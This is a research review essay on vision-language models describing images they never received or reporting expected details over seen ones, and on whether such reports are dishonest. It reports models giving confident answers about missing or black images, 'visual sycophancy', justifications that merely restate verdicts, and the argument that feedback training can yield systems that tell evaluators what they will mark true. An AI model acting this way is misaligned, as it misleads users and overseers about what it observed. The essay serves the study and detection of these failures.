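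The "mirage-like" label is weak evidence of a mirage. Suppose an X-ray shows healthy lungs and the model answers "normal" whether or not it receives the image. The response is labeled mirage-like even if the model read the X-ray correctly. A better test would replace the X-ray with one that shows pneumonia and check whether the answer changes.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer directly from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of a false image and answer from that. They base this partly on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best and the question text helped least. For the model Ovis, reading the question made the right answer about a third less likely on average on VQA-RAD, but about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro. However, if selecting questions that seemed to require an image separated the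 two causes, training probes only on those questions should have improved them on the other benchmarks, and it did not. They present the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that a false image inside the model produces the answers.

### Developers' own tests

Before Phantom-0, OpenAI tested for the same behaviour by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the others from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI classes these failures as deception, although a false report isn't necessarily dishonest.

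| Model, with thinking on | Output rules in the prompt | Responses that failed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not separated | 87% |
| GPT-5 | Not separated | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Strict / lenient | 34.3% / 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Strict / lenient | 88.8% / 54% |

GPT-5's 9% seems to conflict with its high mirage rate on Phantom-0. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some requests with images or other important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. This training may not carry over fully to other kinds of request, such as questions about bird photographs or brain scans. The settings also differed, since Asadi and colleagues included tests with reasoning reduced or switched off. Their judge may have been stricter too, because it counted as a mirage any response that neither admitted the image was missing nor expressed doubt.

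The disagreement had largely disappeared by GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's own test found failures in more than half of responses. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict rules such as "Only output an integer", which prevent the model from explaining that the image is missing. Strict rules can't account for the whole increase, because the failure rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% under lenient rules.

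Later system cards emphasise other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) measures deception on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers coding tasks and questions that need an unavailable search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is encouraging, but a model that admits it can't search may still describe a photograph it never received.

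Anthropic's test is closer to Phantom-0. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test includes 500 prompts that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Because it mixes different kinds of missing input, its results aren't directly comparable with those of an image-only test.

Training can greatly reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that standard training never teaches a model how to respond when the visual evidence is missing or wrong. After ten base models were taught how to respond in these cases, their mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and the remaining ones came from wrong images of the right type, such as a scan unrelated to the question. But the models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

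### Comparison with hallucinations in people

People in the experiments on conditioned hallucinations also reported something that wasn't there, after learning to expect a tone whenever a checkerboard appeared. But the real tones in that task were very faint, so they were hard to tell apart from silence. A VLM doesn't have this difficulty when an image is missing, because its input contains no image tokens. The models can sometimes use this information, since their answers to some questions do state that there is no image.

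The models' reports also contain more detail than the people's. People pressed a button to report a single tone they had heard many times before. Gemini 3 Pro, asked what language a newspaper was in when no image had been supplied, answered "Spanish" and quoted mastheads and headlines. On a lower thinking setting, the same model answered "Chinese" and quoted Chinese phrases. Either answer could plausibly follow a question about a newspaper. A person who opened an email about a photograph would presumably notice if nothing was attached, however strongly they had expected a picture.

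## When is a mistaken report of an observation dishonest?

When a model answers a question about an image it never received, OpenAI classes the answer as deception. We don't usually call a witness deceptive for sincerely misremembering the colour of a car. Both have made false reports, but a report can be false without being dishonest.

### Four standards for a report

A report is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes, even if it is false. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty as sincerity, so an honest AI system is one that accurately reports its beliefs. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and nothing in the data shows it. If the AI concludes that there is no wind and says so, its answer is honest even if the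 wind is strong.

A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. The provenance of a claim is where it came from, which a speaker can report by saying whether they saw, inferred or assumed it. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of VLM hallucinations, make a similar distinction. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, because it is a plausible inference. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach, because the location didn't come from the picture, even though it may be correct.

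The table applies these standards to a model that answers "four", without qualification, when asked how many legs a dog in a picture has.

| Standard | The model never encoded the fifth leg | The model encoded it, but the expectation won | Nobody supplied an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | False | False | Probably true of the dog the user had in mind |
| Sincerity | Sincere | Depends on what counts as belief | Depends on whether the model registers that there is no image |
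| Calibration | Good on everyday photographs, poor on altered ones | Good on everyday photographs, poor on altered ones | Good if the user had an ordinary dog in mind |
| Provenance | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |

A confident answer of "four" about a missing photograph can therefore be true and well calibrated, but it is still a bad report because it implies that the model has looked at a picture. The position paper *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) likewise treats poor calibration, weak source monitoring and too low a threshold for making claims as separate possible causes of hallucination. It adds that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be poorly calibrated.

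### Honest mistake or misreport?

Philosophers traditionally define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. Some philosophers don't require an intention to deceive, because a defendant can lie to a court even when they know it won't believe them.

Researchers who study language models also disagree about whether dishonesty requires a motive. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination by giving the model a reason to lie, for example by telling it to act as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. A neutral question about how many legs a dog has gives the model no such reason, so "four" would not be a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) requires no motive and defines a "knowing falsehood" as one that the model believes to be false. By that definition, a model that has encoded the fifth leg but answers "four" might be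 telling a knowing falsehood.

The best argument that such a mistake is honest is that having evidence is different from believing what it shows. An eyewitness's brain can register a detail that never becomes part of what the witness thinks happened. Many of the people in Nartker and colleagues' experiments who denied seeing an unexpected line could still say where it had been, yet nobody would accuse them of lying. Similarly, activations halfway through a network can favour "five" before the model has reached a conclusion. If the model then concludes "four" and answers "four", it reports its conclusion accurately. The models' responses to warnings support this view, because a person who was hiding the fifth leg could easily comply with "Count only what you actually see", but the models in CounterCount mostly kept answering "four".

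The best argument for calling the error a misreport is that a system can misstate what it has found without any part of it lying. For example, a hospital's radiologist might record a fracture, while a receptionist who hasn't read the file tells the family that nothing is broken because falls of this kind rarely break bones. The receptionist is sincere, but the hospital has misreported its own finding. A VLM that has worked out the right count and then incorrectly answers "four" is in much the same position as the hospital. Sometimes the model has even put the right information into words. Qwen3-VL-8B often described correctly which animal was chasing which, then chose the sentence with the opposite meaning.

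Both arguments start from the same events inside the model. They differ on whether to attribute a belief to the model as a whole or to count whatever information it contains.

### What counts as a model's belief?

A model doesn't believe everything that a probe can read from its activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether language models could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could often identify the source even when the models' own answers did not. But for short chat messages, a simple classifier that counted words did slightly better (a d' of 1.73) than the typical probe (1.35). The information was already in the text, so reading it from the activations doesn't show that the model had drawn any conclusion.

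*Telling FIBS* lists several criteria for belief, any one of which is enough. One is that the model did well on training data that it could have predicted only by learning the fact. This is a reasonable test of whether a model believes that dogs have four legs, but it can't settle how many legs the model believes a particular dog has in a picture it has never processed.

Another approach is to look for a pattern in what the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. They gave language models 500 cases each on kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that called for probabilities, decisions or bets. They tested whether a single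 number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, could predict its answers to questions they had held back. The predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

This test could separate an honest mistake from a misreport. Suppose a model's evidence and expectation together favour four legs over five by 2 to 1, so it gives five legs a one-in-three chance. It should refuse an even bet on five legs but accept one that pays more than 2 to 1. If it bets this way, it believes the dog probably has four legs, and its answer of "four" is sincere. If it answers "four" but takes the even bet on five, its answer misreports the belief shown by its bets. If no single probability fits its answers, it may have no settled belief about the dog, and neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes it well.

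Smolin and Wilder used only text, so their results don't show what a VLM believes about a picture. The evidence on VLMs is mixed. Wrong leg counts look more like honest mistakes, because models tend to repeat the expected number even when researchers warn them or ask them to check. Errors on scenes with reversed roles look more like misreports, because a model's description can contradict its choice of sentence.

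The answer may also depend on when we question the model. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, then questioned separate copies that shared that opening. The models' beliefs changed noticeably as they reasoned. A VLM could therefore believe "five" after describing the picture and "four" a few sentences later.

It is easier to judge where a model's answer came from than whether the model believes it. If a model is asked how many legs the dog in an image has, an unqualified "four" implies that it counted them, whatever it believes. That implication is false if the answer came from what dogs are usually like. The error could still be innocent if the model can't tell counting from recall.

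### Does the model register that the image is missing?

When a model has no usable image, the sincerity of its report depends on whether it has registered the problem. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open-weight VLMs 1,000 questions each about photographs, then replaced every photograph with a black image. They counted a model as having registered the change if a statement such as "The image is completely black" became at least 4.5 times as likely per token.

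In 47.8% of the 9,000 cases, the model registered the change and either refused to answer or reported that the image was blank. In 28.1%, it registered the change and its predictions shifted, but it gave a definite answer anyway. In 18.6%, it registered the change but predicted nearly the same words as before. In 5.6%, it didn't register the change.

Hong and Quan call the definite answers in the 28.1% "visual sycophancy" and offer "visual akrasia" as an alternative, from the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgment. Both names suggest that the model had concluded the image was blank, which the measurements don't establish. A statement can become 4.5 times as likely and still be very unlikely. Linear probes could distinguish black images from photographs at least 99% of the time in every model, including one that almost always answered and one that almost never did. Some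 questions also have sensible answers without a picture, and a black image is still an image, so these figures don't apply directly to a failed upload.

The differences between models show that this behaviour is avoidable. Qwen3-VL-32B registered the black image and declined to answer in 98.0% of cases, while Pixtral-12B registered it and answered anyway in 71.8%. A user would struggle to notice the problem from the text. Two people read a sample of 25 of these answers and agreed that 20 were direct answers with no sign that anything was wrong with the image.

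### Can models tell what they were given from what they made up?

To report where its information came from, a model has to keep track of what it received and what it produced. Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open-weight models using only text. In each trial, the model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up. It then had to say whether it had been given the word or had produced it.

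When the question came straight away, the models always identified their own words correctly. In a second experiment, they completed 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the given words but only 38% of their own, attributing most of their own words to the user. Most models had a d' close to zero, meaning they could barely distinguish the two sources, and they tended to answer "given". People make the same kind of error on similar tasks, but their accuracy is well above chance.

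Llama 3.3 70B did much better, with a d' of 2.01 after 10 pairs. Telling it whether each answer was right raised this to 2.28, but it then tended to give wrong answers higher confidence ratings than right ones. Some failures may have happened simply because the models lost the earliest turns of long sessions, as Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum conversation length at the software's default.

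A VLM could make a similar mistake if it guesses early in a conversation that a dog has four legs, then later treats the guess as something the user said or the picture showed. An image arrives as a distinct set of tokens, which may make its content easier to tell apart from the model's own words, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Asking a model for its reason isn't a reliable way to find out what it saw either. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 VLMs 198 portraits, some real photographs and the rest AI-made versions. The models judged each one and gave a one-sentence reason. When they said a face was too smooth, their accuracy was 24.4 points above its usual level on AI portraits but 77.6 points below it on real photographs, so the reason mostly restated the verdict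 that a portrait was AI-made. Almost none of the 3,738 reasons mentioned intuition or doubt, whereas 49.1% of the people who judged the same portraits said they relied partly on a feeling. A model that writes "I counted the legs" may similarly be restating its answer instead of describing how it got there.

### Seeing the difference but answering badly

The portraits also show that a model can report badly even when it discriminates well. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits, but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Its sensitivity (d') was 3.41, compared with an average of 2.33 for people in their twenties. Its criterion was −0.97, a strong lean towards "AI", while people of all ages were close to zero. It scored 88.6%, almost the same as people in their twenties, but with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion it would have been right about 96% of the time.

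GPT-5.6 Sol leaned the other way, towards "real", but only by 0.44, and scored 92.8%. Both models date from July 2026. Of the models tested a month earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had a criterion of −1.10 and Llama 4 Maverick +1.45.

A misplaced criterion is a calibration error and doesn't require that Fable 5 secretly believed the photographs were real. The criterion is also sensitive to context. When Kim and colleagues varied the four labelled examples at the start of the prompt, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, though part of this was random variation between runs.

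If a VLM has similarly good evidence about legs but too strict a criterion for reporting an unusual number, developers could make it require less evidence. It would then report five legs on more ordinary dogs. Since ordinary dogs are so much more common, even a small rise in that error rate could outweigh the benefit outside a test.

### Training models to use what they encode

Developers can also train a model to make better use of the information it encodes. Laubrock compared six base models with the versions that had been post-trained to act as assistants, using only text. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could separate true from false almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. One model, Apertus 1.5 8B, answered with a sensitivity (d') of −0.88 before post-training, which means it was more likely to call a false statement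 true than a true one. After training on example conversations, its d' was 4.54, the highest the test could measure.

Post-training had the opposite effect on judgments about who wrote a text, lowering d' by 0.34 on average. Laubrock then trained another base model, OLMo 2 7B, on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as human or AI writing.

| Test material | d' without the labelled articles | d' with them |
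|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The features that distinguished AI-written news from human-written news gave the wrong answer on the chat messages, but the model still relied on them. Labelled pictures of altered animals might teach a VLM to report the legs it has encoded, but they might also teach it a similarly unreliable rule, such as answering "three" whenever an ordinary dog stands with one leg hidden behind another.

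Post-training also changed how models used an expectation stated in the prompt. Telling a model that 80% of the texts are by AI, instead of 20%, should raise its log-odds that a text is by AI by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. If VLMs respond similarly, telling them how often images are altered could easily make them overestimate or underestimate the chance that an image is altered.

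Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system can instead learn to give whatever answer an evaluator would mark as true. This looks the same as honesty in training, but differs from it when the evaluator can't check the answer. The problem is minor when a model reports how many legs a dog has, because people can count them, but serious when the model can detect a faint mark on a scan that its evaluators can't.

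### Checking reports from outside

If a model can't reliably report its sources, software could look for warning signs while the model writes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors that use a VLM's internal activity or output probabilities to flag objects that aren't in the picture. They compared the detectors with a rule that uses only a word's position in the caption, since hallucinations are more common towards the end. Averaged over six VLMs, the rule reached an AUC of 0.80, and the best detector reached 0.81.

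Two detectors based on attention depended almost entirely on word position. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, they worked nearly as well after the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one. When the prompt asked for small and inconspicuous objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions and both detectors fell to near chance. Other detectors responded to the picture, and combining all seven with word position raised the AUC for this model from 0.83 to 0.89. But the detectors need access to the model's internals or its output probabilities, which users of closed models often don't have.

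Removing the picture and asking again is a simpler check, though it requires a second run. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture, and a changed answer can also mislead. Without the picture of the five-legged dog, the model may ask for the image instead of answering "four". That would suggest that the model had used the visible legs when it had only recognised the dog. Changing only the legs would be a better test, but it requires knowing in advance which detail to change.

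A model can also decline to answer when the picture seems to have had little influence on its answer. Hong and Quan used their measurements to choose which half of the questions each model should answer. Average accuracy on those questions was 76.0%, compared with 71.3% on all of them. Out of 1,000 questions, a typical model would avoid 167 wrong answers but withhold 333 right ones. That may be worthwhile for medical scans, where a person can take over, but it withholds too many right answers for most everyday questions. Pixtral-12B, the model that most often registered the black image but answered anyway, did not benefit.

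Training models to abstain can backfire. When Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real pictures over its answers to black ones, its rate of invented answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They had chosen the training examples with an early version of their method, which mistook many refusals for invented answers, so the training may have taught the model not to refuse. A second attempt made the model so cautious that its accuracy fell by 10.7 points. However, other researchers have greatly reduced mirages through training.

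Provenance marking is less demanding than abstention. The model still answers, but it labels each claim as seen, inferred or assumed. For the dog, it might write "dogs usually have four legs, but I haven't counted these", so the user knows to check. The drawbacks are longer replies and the risk of false reassurance, because the same model writes both the claim and the label. Developers would need to test the labels on pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. If a model labels "four legs" as seen for both the ordinary dog and the five-legged one, at least one of those labels is wrong.
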